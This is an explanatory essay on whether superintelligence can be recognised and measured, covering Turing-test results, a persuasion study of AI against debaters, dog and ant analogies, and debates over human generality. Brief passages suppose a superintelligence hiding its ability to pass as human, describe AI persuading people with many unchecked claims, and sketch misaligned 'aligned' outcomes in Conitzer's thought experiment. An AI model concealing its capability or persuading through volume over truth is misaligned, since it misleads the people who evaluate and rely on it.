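In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, interrogators were more likely to be right when they judged a witness to be human for not knowing something that any AI should know. Knowing too much can therefore reveal a machine. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is rather than how intelligent. A superintelligence could pass only by keeping its answers within the human range, so passing can't show that a system is more intelligent than people.

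### When the conversation is demanding

However, a much smarter mind should stand out in conversation when the subject is hard enough. An examiner can ask for a proof, a diagnosis or a plan for a new railway, all by typing. In a large study of persuasion, a machine did better than skilled people in conversation.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and registered their plans before collecting the data. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation in which a person or an AI system argued for the position, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The table shows, in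 percentage points, how much more each group of human persuaders moved opinion than the neutral chat did, and how much more the AI systems moved it than those humans did.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

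All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they moved opinion by 9.7 points. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

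In the fourth experiment, participants talked with either a professional canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence.

The effects on opinion mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

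The AI's advantage seems to have come largely from how much it could write, and how fast. Its messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, human and AI, how far opinion moved correlated closely with the number of claims and less closely with the number of accurate claims.

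This looks more like Vinge's "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind that runs faster, than like a mind that reasons better than any human. Even so, a system that can match elite debaters at their own pace and beat them when it runs faster is superhuman at persuading strangers by text, which is one of the many domains a superintelligence would have to master. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that the results may not carry over to face-to-face conversation.

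The experiments also show how hard it is to recognize superiority during a conversation. The researchers could measure a lead of about five points because they had thousands of conversations and a control group, but a participant could judge only from one conversation at a time. Participants did rate the AI's arguments as stronger when it could write at full length, but they were bad at telling whether its claims were true. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

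A good test avoids this problem by using questions whose answers people can check. A mathematician may be able to verify a proof she could never have found, and anyone can see whether a predicted storm arrived. Testing a system is much harder when the examiner has to judge its answers by how convincing they sound.

### How far a conversation should change someone's mind

The item response model can be used to estimate roughly how much evidence a conversation provides about ability. Suppose a listener is trying to tell whether a speaker has ability 3 or ability 6, and a friendly chat amounts to 40 easy items. A speaker with ability 6 would get all 40 right 99.5 percent of the time, and a speaker with ability 3 would do so 91 percent of the time, so a flawless chat is only about 1.1 times as likely from the more capable speaker. On hard items that the two speakers get right with probabilities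 0.953 and 0.5, five correct answers in a row are about 25 times as likely from the more capable speaker, since (0.953 / 0.5)⁵ ≈ 25.

If the listener initially put the odds of ability 6 at 1 to 100, the chat would barely change those odds, while the five hard questions would raise them to about 1 to 4. The exact figures depend on the made-up abilities, but the contrast between the chat and the hard questions doesn't. An ordinary conversation is weak evidence against superintelligence because a superintelligence could easily produce one. It would be stronger evidence only if the other person had asked for something hard.

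Fluent conversation is also weak evidence for superintelligence, since both ordinary people and machines with serious gaps are fluent. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg said that people outside the technology industry sometimes ask him whether AI doesn't already have human intelligence, since it speaks more languages than they do, knows more recipes and can explain their tax return. These abilities are real, and in some of them AI is far ahead of any individual. But a chat about recipes would not expose two of the weaknesses Legg listed in AI systems of the time, which were bad at learning a new job over weeks and at working out which of two cars in a picture is really bigger when one is further away.

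In Legg's own test for artificial general intelligence, testers look for an ordinary task that the machine fails. This test is much better at finding such gaps, especially because he would give the testers a month or two and let them examine the system's inner workings. It can show that a system has no obvious gaps compared with a typical person, but to measure how far a system exceeds people, testers need problems so hard that the system gets some of them wrong.

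## Would a superintelligence stand to us as we stand to a dog?

The comparison supposes that a superintelligence would stand to people as an owner stands to a dog. A dog can learn that dinner comes at six and that a certain person brings it, but it has no concept of the wages that paid for the food, the shop that sold it or the farm that raised the chicken. On this view, people would notice some of what a superintelligence did, and might even rely on it, but would lack the concepts to understand the rest.

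On his podcast in 2025, Steven Bartlett discussed one version of the comparison with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a dog sees its owner leave the house but cannot grasp what a podcast is. Klee's *The place of humans in machine society* describes a dog called Jasper, whose food people order online and keep in dog-proof containers. PA Consulting's *What do dogs and artificial intelligence have in common?* claims more broadly that people can no more understand an AI's thinking than a dog can understand a person's.

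Other versions of the comparison use ants. Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (2016) discusses a talk in which the writer Sam Harris suggested that an AI might eventually treat people in the way of its projects as humans treat ants on a building site. In *Ants and the superintelligence*, Feld (2016) traced his own ant analogy to the essay "The AI Revolution: Our Immortality or Extinction".

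The choice of animal implies how a superintelligence would treat people, as well as the size of the gap between us. Stephenson's *Remarks on AI from NZ* arranges animals by how aware they are of people and how much they depend on them. A dragonfly probably sees a person much as a person sees a cloud, crows recognise individual people, and sheep need people for food and protection. People look after their dogs but don't care about the ants on a building site. The dog comparison therefore assumes that a superintelligence would look after people, which doesn't follow from its being harder to understand.

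### A missing fact and a missing concept

In the smart-person comparison, both sides have the same concepts. Von Neumann and his neighbour both knew what rain, a wage and a proof were, although von Neumann could do far more with proofs. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a superintelligence as exceeding von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. That gap would be enormous, but the minds would still be of the same general sort.

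The dog's problem is different because it lacks the concept of a wage. Someone who has the concept can ask how much a job pays, or work out that a neighbour who has lost her wage may switch to cheaper dog food. A dog can do neither, however carefully it watches the neighbour.

People often know as little as a dog does about where their dinner comes from, but unlike a dog, they can ask questions about what they don't know. A contributor to Edge, a website that publishes essays by scientists and other thinkers, listed things she did not understand about an ordinary day, such as how the oil for her heating got from a distant oilfield to her house, where her porridge came from, and how anyone runs a supermarket chain. Someone in the right trade could answer most of these questions in an afternoon.

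### What dogs can learn

Research supports the comparison's assumption that a dog knows about dinner. Researchers in the laboratory of the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov fed a dog every 30 minutes. When they skipped a feeding, the dog still began to salivate at about the thirtieth minute. Therese Rehn and Linda Keeling (2011) studied 12 pet dogs whose owners left them alone for half an hour, two hours or four hours. The dogs greeted their owners more energetically after two hours than after half an hour, but four hours made little further difference.

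Dogs also learn words. IEET's *Making Dogs Smarter Than Humans* reports the psychologist Stanley Coren's finding that the average dog has a vocabulary of about 165 words and the smartest up to about 250. John Pilley and Alliston Reid (2011) taught a Border collie called Chaser the names of 1,022 objects over three years. When they asked her to fetch toys by name from groups of 20, she got at least 18 right each time.

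Another Border collie, Rico, could work out what a new word meant. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues (2004) put a new toy among seven whose names he knew, then asked for it by a name he had never heard. He brought the new toy in seven of ten sessions, whereas guessing would have succeeded about one time in eight. Few dogs are this good with names. Claudia Fugazza and colleagues (2021) spent three months teaching pet dogs the names of toys, and most of the dogs showed no sign of learning them.

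Dogs are more consistently good at reading human gestures. In the usual test, an experimenter hides food under one of two cups and points to that cup. Emily Bray and colleagues (2021) gave this test to 375 eight-week-old puppies. The puppies chose the correct cup more often than chance, but did no better than chance without a cue, so they weren't simply smelling the food.

Nobody has tested whether dogs have a concept of wages, so the evidence that they don't understand how their owners provide dinner is less direct. But Britta Osthaus and colleagues (2005) found that dogs struggle with much simpler connections. Their dogs learned to pull a string to get a treat that was out of reach. When the experimenters crossed two strings and tied a treat to only one, the dogs tended to choose the end nearest the treat, which belonged to the wrong string. If dogs struggle to follow a string in plain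 view, they are unlikely to understand that their owner's job pays for their food.

IEET's article also reports that average dogs match a human two-year-old at counting, reasoning and recognising words and gestures. A two-year-old has no concept of wages either, but she will learn it within a few years without anyone changing her brain, and the dog never will. The premise of the comparison is therefore sound, provided it is about what a mind can learn rather than what it already knows.

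The comparison is weaker where it places dogs, humans and superintelligence on a single scale. Conscious Entities objected to Harris's argument by asking what machines would be better at. The same question applies to dogs, which follow a scent far better than people do. The Marginalian's *The Genius of Dogs* (2013) quotes a book on dog cognition which says that an animal or person with a good memory for faces may have a poor one for routes or events. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects the idea that intelligence is a single linear quantity. A superintelligence could lack some concepts that people have, just as people lack whatever concepts a dog forms by smelling a lamp post.

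### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence is a humanlike mind that runs faster, similar to Vinge's "weak superhumanity". Bostrom's example is a computer emulation of a human brain running 10,000 times faster than the original, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. AISafety.info's *Human-level is not the limit* describes something similar, a hive of thousands or millions of supergeniuses who share information instantly.

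Quality superintelligence is Bostrom's term for a mind "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter", as quoted by The Partially Examined Life (2015). The dog comparison illustrates this form of superintelligence. Neither a dog that thought 10,000 times faster nor a group of 10,000 dogs would find out about wages.

Bostrom compared humans with other animals to argue that quality of intelligence is an advantage separate from speed and numbers. Other animals lack complex structured language and do little long-term planning, and neither speed nor numbers seems to explain why. Elephants and whales have larger brains than people and may well have more raw computing power. Ants live in large, well-organized societies but have not developed human abilities, while small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have nearly all of those abilities. Something about how human brains work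 must account for part of the difference.

Bostrom also drew on people who have one specific cognitive deficit but are otherwise normal. Someone with congenital amusia cannot recognise or hum a simple tune, yet may be excellent at everything else. He inferred that musical ability needs dedicated circuitry as well as general brainpower. If people can lack one such talent without being less intelligent overall, there may be other talents that no human has. A machine could have them without more computing power than a brain.

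Of the two arguments, the animal argument better supports the dog comparison. A person with amusia lacks the talent for hearing what makes a tune a tune, but she can still grasp the concept of a melody, read a score and study the physics of sound. If a superintelligence had a talent for spotting weather patterns that nobody else could see, people might likewise be unable to do what it did but able to understand what it was doing.

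A mind that was better at finding patterns could also reach new concepts sooner. *What's so dangerous about AI anyway?* gives the example of dog breeding. People noticed long ago that puppies resemble their parents, and used this to create breeds. Much later, Charles Darwin combined that observation with others to develop the theory of natural selection. Breeders had much of the evidence for thousands of years, so a better pattern-finder could presumably have reached the theory much earlier.

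Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, doubts that facts about people support conclusions about a mind far beyond theirs. In his exchange with Aaronson, he compared superintelligence to "superpower" in the comics. Anyone can define the word as flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, he argued, but no single physiology produces all of these, and nobody will gain them by taking more steroids. He also sees no basis for extrapolating g beyond the human range.

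Aaronson replied that the human brain evolved under tight constraints. It had to fit through the birth canal, be carried around and run on little energy, and natural selection never favored a talent for algebraic number theory. He saw no reason to think the brain was close to the limit of what physics allows. Intelligence above the human level is therefore probably possible, but his argument doesn't show whether it would involve new concepts or only better use of the old ones. Pinker's warning applies mostly to people who treat the possible improvement over humans as if its size were already known.

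### If ants gave the orders

In the thought experiment *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Vincent Conitzer puts humans in the place of the superintelligence and ants in the place of humans. He supposes that ants have somehow managed to align humans, meaning that humans do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. He describes seven ways this might go, each as a short memoir by one of the humans.

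| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Build bridges and fight anteaters, but do no science | Colonies die of a disease, and the humans don't know what to do |
| Whatever gives them the most satisfaction from killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them next to colonies |
| Study the world in their spare time, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus, but the colonies collapse |
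| Give information and never intervene | They can report where food is, but cannot explain infection |
| Take only actions that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the ants and ant hills unmodified | They colonise other planets to protect ants that must stay on Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council of humans argues about what that might be |

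The ants could not have prevented the anteater farms by giving clearer orders, because they have no concept of a farm. They also couldn't have understood afterwards what had gone wrong. Conitzer contrasts this with familiar warnings about AI, such as the machine that turns everything into paperclips, in which the mistake is obvious in hindsight. People dealing with a superintelligence might never be able to understand what had happened to them.

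The memoirs also distinguish understanding an action from benefiting from it, a distinction the dog comparison obscures. An antifungal would save the ants whether or not they understood it, just as a vaccine protects a dog that doesn't know what it is for. In the memoirs where humans may act only in ways the ants can recognise, the colonies collapse. A superintelligence that could act only in ways humans recognise would be safer in one respect but much less useful.

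Conitzer assumes, without claiming it is true, that a superintelligence would be as far above people as people are above ants, and asks what would follow. He also considers that AI may have "not much further to go". In that case, it might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. With enough effort and help, people could still follow its reasons and usefully contribute to decisions. This would be true of any superintelligence only if nothing important is permanently beyond human understanding.

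### The claim that people can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch, in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, called people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand, given enough time and memory. If he is right, the comparison with a dog is misleading, because humans have crossed a threshold that dogs have not and there is no second threshold above it.

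The argument begins with a simple imaginary machine that Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on a paper tape according to a fixed table of rules. Turing proved that one such machine can be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other step by step, and so compute anything the other can, if the other's table of rules is written on its tape. He had modelled the steps on how a person calculates with pencil and paper, and a person with enough paper could also imitate any of these machines.

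A superintelligence running on a computer would be carrying out a computation, so a person could work through the same steps by hand, although a minute of the machine's thought might take many lifetimes. On this view, the machine's only advantages are speed and memory, and people can add to both with notebooks, computers and other tools they invent.

Deutsch's claim rests on explanation as well as imitation. People make up explanations, criticise them and replace them with better ones, and he sees no limit to this process. In his view, saying that some other mind could understand a part of the world that humans could never explain is much like appealing to the supernatural.

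History gives the claim some support. Nobody in 1700 had the concept of a gene or an electromagnetic wave, yet teenagers now learn about both at school with essentially the same brains as their ancestors. Language lets people build an unlimited number of new sentences from a limited vocabulary, and writing lets one generation start where the last one stopped. Dogs have neither language nor writing. A dog named Chaser knew the names of a thousand objects, but she could not use them to tell another dog about an object it had never seen.

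The pseudonymous DragonGod argued against comparing humans to ants and earthworms in *Why do people think humans are stupid?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. DragonGod suspected that the median human is closer in kind to the best possible superintelligence of limited size than to a honeybee. Some concepts are too large for anyone's working memory, but people can get around this with pen and paper, a phone or a laptop. According to DragonGod, a motivated and intelligent person with enough time and resources could apparently grasp anything.

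### Doubts about universality

A common rebuttal, raised by one reader of DragonGod's post, is that an ant is also a universal computer. With unlimited time and memory, an ant's brain might be able to run any program, but nobody expects ants to understand tax law. DragonGod replied that universal learning is a property of the learning software, not the neural hardware. That is a fair answer, but it means that Turing's proof cannot show whether human learning is universal. That depends on how human learning works, which is a question for psychology and neuroscience.

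A person can also carry out a program without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle illustrated this in 1980 by imagining a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. His answers are fluent, but he doesn't know what they mean. A person who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand could likewise arrive at the plan for a new medicine without knowing why it works. Deutsch's argument requires that people also be able to find the explanation, which Turing's theorem doesn't guarantee.

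Differences between people also raise a problem for the claim that humans are universal. Another of DragonGod's readers asked whether the claim was true of someone with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90, and at what point it suddenly became true. DYEL's *Ted Chiang's Understand*, a podcast episode that covers Deutsch's theory, asks whether the dumbest person a listener knows could really make new advances in quantum physics. If not, either some people fall below the threshold or the threshold is not sharp. And if universality comes in degrees, a machine could have more of it than the cleverest person.

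A defender of universality can reply that the slower learner lacks time, interest or good teaching, and would master the subject given a few centuries. Nobody lives long enough to test this, but everyday experience is some evidence against it, since most teachers have met students who stopped making progress in a subject despite hard work and plenty of help.

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn gave the opposing view its usual name, "cognitive closure". A mind is cognitively closed to a property of the world if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. Monkeys may be able to grasp properties that rats cannot, and humans may be able to grasp properties that monkeys cannot. McGinn thought it very likely that humans have limits too. He believed that the link between brain and consciousness is natural but permanently beyond human understanding.

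Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that the monkey is a poor model for this. A monkey is not baffled by electrons, because it cannot understand a question about them. People understand the question of how brains produce consciousness, even if they can't answer it. People differ from dogs in the same important way. But Dennett's reply covers only questions that people can already ask. If there are questions that nobody can formulate, they would not trouble people, just as the price of wheat does not trouble a dog.

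Conitzer gives quantum physics as possible evidence of a limit, because a century of work has not produced a good intuitive understanding of it. The example can also support the other side, because in this case the lack of intuition has not held back the science. Physicists use the theory to make extremely accurate predictions and to design lasers, with the help of mathematics, an aid that people invented. Whether this counts as grasping the theory depends on what "grasping" means.

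No observation seems able to settle whether some concepts are permanently beyond human understanding. A reader asked DragonGod what a human would observe if there were something no human could grasp. They would probably see a problem that experts had been stuck on for a long time, but a problem that humans could solve with another hundred years of work would look the same.

### How a difference in speed becomes a difference in kind

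Even if people could understand anything given enough time, they may understand it too late. Another reply to DragonGod imagines a medieval lord fighting someone who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord has an ordinary human brain and could learn the recipe in a week, but that won't help him if he first encounters gunpowder when it brings down his castle wall.

An example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a researcher is checking which of 1,000 medicines are dangerous in combination. Ordinary software cannot make these judgements for her. Each combination takes her ten seconds of careful thought, and she works eight hours a day. A second mind makes the same judgements in the same way, but a million times faster and without breaks.

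| Medicines taken together | Combinations to judge | Researcher | Faster mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 173 days | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 158 years | 28 minutes |
| 4 | 41,417,124,750 | 39,000 years | 5 days |
| 5 | About 8.25 trillion | 7.8 million years | 2.6 years |

The researcher can make every judgement involved, and she could check any entry in the faster mind's results and agree with it. But she can't produce the list for three medicines in her lifetime, so a hospital that needs it this week has to get it from the faster mind or do without.

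The figure of a million is only illustrative, but hardware could allow a speedup of about that size. In his interview with Google DeepMind, Legg compared the brain with a data centre. The brain uses about 20 watts, and its signals run at roughly 100 cycles per second and travel at about 30 metres per second. A data centre can use 200 megawatts, run at 10 billion cycles per second and send signals at the speed of light. Its figures are ten million to a hundred million times the brain's. These advantages don't translate directly into speed of thought, because a machine may need many more steps than a brain to reach the same conclusion. A smaller advantage would still matter. In the persuasion experiments described in the previous section, the AI wrote roughly 500 times as many words per second as the elite debaters. A mind with that advantage would finish the list for three medicines in about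 38 days.

If the researcher hired 1,000 colleagues, they would get through the combinations of three in about two months. But some work can't be divided this way. If each of a plan's ten million steps depends on the result of the one before, a thousand people are no faster than one. At ten seconds a step, a person would need nine and a half years of eight-hour days to work through the plan, while the faster mind would need 100 seconds.

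The table also shows how little speed alone helps when a problem grows this quickly. Within a year, the researcher can check every pair and the faster mind every group of four, so being a million times faster adds only two medicines to the size of group it can check. A good idea can help much more. Suppose the researcher discovers that only medicines broken down by one liver enzyme can be dangerous together, and that this enzyme breaks down 20 of the 1,000. Those 20 form 1,140 possible groups of three, which she can judge in just over three hours. Without the idea, she would have to work 146,000 times faster to finish the groups of three in the same time.

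A researcher who lacks the concept of an enzyme is in something like the dog's position. She can see that certain combinations harm people, but she can't see why, so she can only try every combination. Unlike the dog, she could learn the concept in an hour if someone explained it to her.

Working memory can produce a similar gap. Psychologists estimate that people can hold about four separate items in mind at once. Writing things down makes up for this when people only need to store information, but it helps less when they need to see how 50 things fit together. Someone can check a thousand-page proof line by line, find no mistake and still not understand why the theorem is true. People cope by grouping many items into one, as a chess master sees a familiar defence where a beginner sees eight pieces. But someone has to discover each grouping, and a mind that could hold all 50 items at once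 might never need it.

### How much of the comparison holds

The dog comparison is right about dependence. Klee's dog Jasper lives among doorknobs made for human hands and water sources too high for him to reach, and he has no say in any of it. People could end up in a similar position even if there were no limit to what they could understand in principle. If a superintelligence ran the food supply and changed the plan several times a second, shoppers and government ministers would know that the shelves were full but not why. They might work out the reasons for a given day's changes, but only months later.

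The dog analogy is wrong about explanation. People can ask questions and learn from a rough answer that leaves out most of the detail, as patients do when a surgeon spends five minutes describing an operation that took her fifteen years to master. They can also test an answer by checking what it predicts. A dog cannot ask where its dinner comes from or understand even a simplified answer. PA Consulting overlooks these differences when it claims that people could understand an AI no better than a dog understands them.

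Complex Events' *A Future Artificial Intelligence May Attain Concepts Unknown To Mankind* (2024) suggests that an AI might have concepts it could never communicate to people. This is possible, but neither the research on dogs nor the arguments about universality show that it is true. The dog research does show that one mind can live beside another for years, learn its habits and a thousand of its words, and still not understand most of what the other is doing. Unlike dogs, humans have language, mathematics and a habit of asking why. It would be surprising if these made no difference, but it's only a guess that they are enough for us to understand everything.

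## Are humans general enough to serve as the yardstick?

Some researchers argue that human intelligence is not general at all. In their view, people can learn many things, but only within the range evolution prepared them for, and other minds could learn things no person ever will. If so, a definition that uses humans as the benchmark compares machines with a specialist, and a machine could match people at everything they do without being general either.

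### Tasks that no person can learn

Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, imagines a company that invites someone to test its new AI. The tester asks the AI to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorize a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that the AI is human-level, and most people can't do these things either.

Yampolskiy concluded that human-level intelligence and general intelligence are different. In his usage, an agent is general only if it can learn anything any other agent can learn. People fail this test because software can already do things that no unaided person seems able to learn. It can recover a password from the sound of typing, or use a photograph of someone's retina to predict whether they smoke.

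Yampolskiy suggested showing that a task is beyond people by estimating how fast they could learn it and checking whether 120 years would be enough. The technology writer Kevin Kelly gave a suitable example in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. A search engine can memorize every word on six billion web pages. Someone who read one page a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 17,000 years just to read them.

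These limits apply to people without computers. People wrote the software that reads retinas, and anyone who runs it on a laptop can do the task. So how general people are depends partly on whether their tools count, as it did for Vinge's PhD with a workstation. Yampolskiy's definition also makes AGI and superintelligence the same thing, because an AGI that could learn anything learnable would leave nothing for a superintelligence to add. Genewein and colleagues place the two far apart because they define AGI by the human median.

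Chollet, who defined intelligence as the efficient learning of new skills, takes a middle position. In passages that Yampolskiy quotes, he distinguishes systems by how wide a range of new situations they can handle.

| Chollet's term | What the system can cope with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Expected variation within one task or a fixed set of tasks | A spam filter that catches new spam |
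| Flexibility | Surprises across a broad category of related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Generality | Surprises across everything in human experience | A nurse who retrains as an electrician |
| Universality | Any task that is practical in our universe | A mind that could also learn to hear passwords in typing |

Chollet thinks people are general only "in a limited sense" that falls short of universality. They struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, to plan more than a few years ahead or to reason about four-dimensional space. They are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest unvisited point.

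In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec pictured this unevenness as a landscape. Arithmetic and rote memorization are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are mountain peaks. The peaks are abilities that mattered for survival, so evolution made people very good at them. Moravec compared computers' progress to a flood that had covered the lowlands and was reaching the foothills.

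Kelly also argued from engineering that no design can be the best at everything, so a mind that does everything will always lose to specialized ones. But this trade-off applies only to designs with similar resources. A modern phone takes better pictures than a cheap film camera, although the camera does nothing else. A superintelligence also only has to outperform people, so it could lose to a chess program at chess and to AlphaFold at predicting protein structures, as long as it beat every human at both.

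### The no-free-lunch theorem

Critics of the idea of general intelligence often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem shows that all methods of searching for the best of many options perform equally well on average over every possible problem. A related result covers methods of learning.

Suppose the weather in a town is either wet or dry each day. A forecaster sees Monday's and Tuesday's weather and has to predict Wednesday's. One rule, Repeat, predicts the same weather as Tuesday's. Another, Switch, predicts the opposite. There are eight possible three-day records.

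| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Repeat | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | Wet | Wet | Right | Wrong |
| Wet | Wet | Dry | Wrong | Right |
| Wet | Dry | Wet | Wrong | Right |
| Wet | Dry | Dry | Right | Wrong |
| Dry | Wet | Wet | Right | Wrong |
| Dry | Wet | Dry | Wrong | Right |
| Dry | Dry | Wet | Wrong | Right |
| Dry | Dry | Dry | Right | Wrong |

Each rule is right four times out of eight. For each combination of Monday and Tuesday weather, the table has one record with a wet Wednesday and one with a dry Wednesday. The forecaster has to make the same prediction for both, so she gets exactly one right. This holds for all 16 possible rules, so a superintelligence would also score four.

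Yampolskiy suggested that an AI could escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them. That doesn't work, because a procedure that looks at Monday and Tuesday and then chooses between Repeat and Switch is itself one of the 16 rules.

The result depends on counting all eight records equally, which assumes that Wednesday's weather is unrelated to Tuesday's. Real weather tends to persist. If it stays the same from one day to the next 80 percent of the time, Repeat is right 80 percent of the time and Switch is right 20 percent of the time.

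With longer records, the equal-weight average represents a real town even less well. A 20-day record has 19 day-to-day transitions. The weather stays the same in at least 15 of them in fewer than one in a hundred of all possible records, but in about two thirds of records from a town with 80 percent persistence. Most of the problems in an average over all possible problems have almost no pattern to learn.

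Chollet made the same point about the theorem: the tasks that matter in our universe are not spread evenly over all possible tasks. Real tasks share regularities, many of which come from physics. For example, things usually affect what is near them more than what is far away, and the same laws hold everywhere. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a mind that is good at virtually all real tasks.

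The theorem does show that a learner needs assumptions, such as Repeat's assumption that weather persists. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, infers that whether a learner is general depends on the problems it faces. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorem to reject any definition that requires success at everything computable. Their argument is reasonable if all computable tasks count equally. But Legg and Hutter's measure gives simpler environments more weight, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

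Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it had to learn infinitely many. This would be true if it had to learn every task separately, but someone who has learned arithmetic once can use it for recipes, tax returns and surveying.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", as quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that humans are highly specialized. In his view, they are terrible at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

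Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models come close to this. On chess, he found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747.

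LeCun, Goldfeder and their colleagues responded in a paper. They doubted that brains are approximately universal computers, and argued that it wouldn't matter if they were, because people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People seem general to themselves, they said, because they can't see their own blind spots. Kelly had made a similar objection in 2017, arguing that all computers are equivalent only if time and memory don't matter.

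The fraction is certainly tiny. A rule that turns ten yes-or-no facts into a yes-or-no answer can take 2¹⁰²⁴ different forms, a number with 309 digits. But nearly all of these rules assign answers without any pattern, so people don't lose much by being unable to learn them.

A thought experiment that LeCun described in 2019 is better evidence. Suppose a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. LeCun was sure that the child would never see as well as other people, because the brain's wiring relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. The scrambled signal would still contain all its regularities, and a program could work out the original layout by checking which fibres are often active together. No one has done the experiment, but if LeCun is right, people can fail to learn a pattern that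 is present in the signals their brains receive.

The chess argument is weaker on its own. Losing to a computer shows that people have limited ability at chess, not that they lack generality, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define as consistent success up to some level of difficulty. Chess is evidence of specialization only when compared with a harder task that people do well. Walking across a cluttered room has proved harder to program than beating a grandmaster, so people, like specialists, succeed at what seems to be the harder task and fail at the easier one. If researchers instead rate difficulty by how hard people find each task, this pattern disappears and people look more general than they are.

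Hassabis's strongest evidence is how much people have learned that evolution could not have prepared them for, from calculus to flying airliners. LeCun's strongest evidence is that people can't learn some useful patterns unaided, such as the sound of a password, even though those patterns are learnable. Both can be right, because the human range extends far beyond what hunter-gatherers needed but stops well short of everything learnable. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people can quickly learn a wide range of impressive things, so much of the dispute is about whether to call that range "general".

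The two men agreed more about the language models of the time. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both thought large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. In May, Hassabis said AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, while LeCun suggested that current language models weren't intelligent, because intelligence means solving new problems without prior training.

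### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead of AGI. An SAI can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. It doesn't need to have these skills already, because SAI, like Chollet's definition of intelligence, is based on how well a system learns. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure this by how fast it learns.

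They judge a definition by whether it describes something possible, uses its terms consistently and gives researchers a way to measure progress. In their view, Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI is inconsistent, because a well-educated adult is not general. Legg and Hutter's measure is impossible to satisfy, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, is too hard to test because the list of such work keeps growing.

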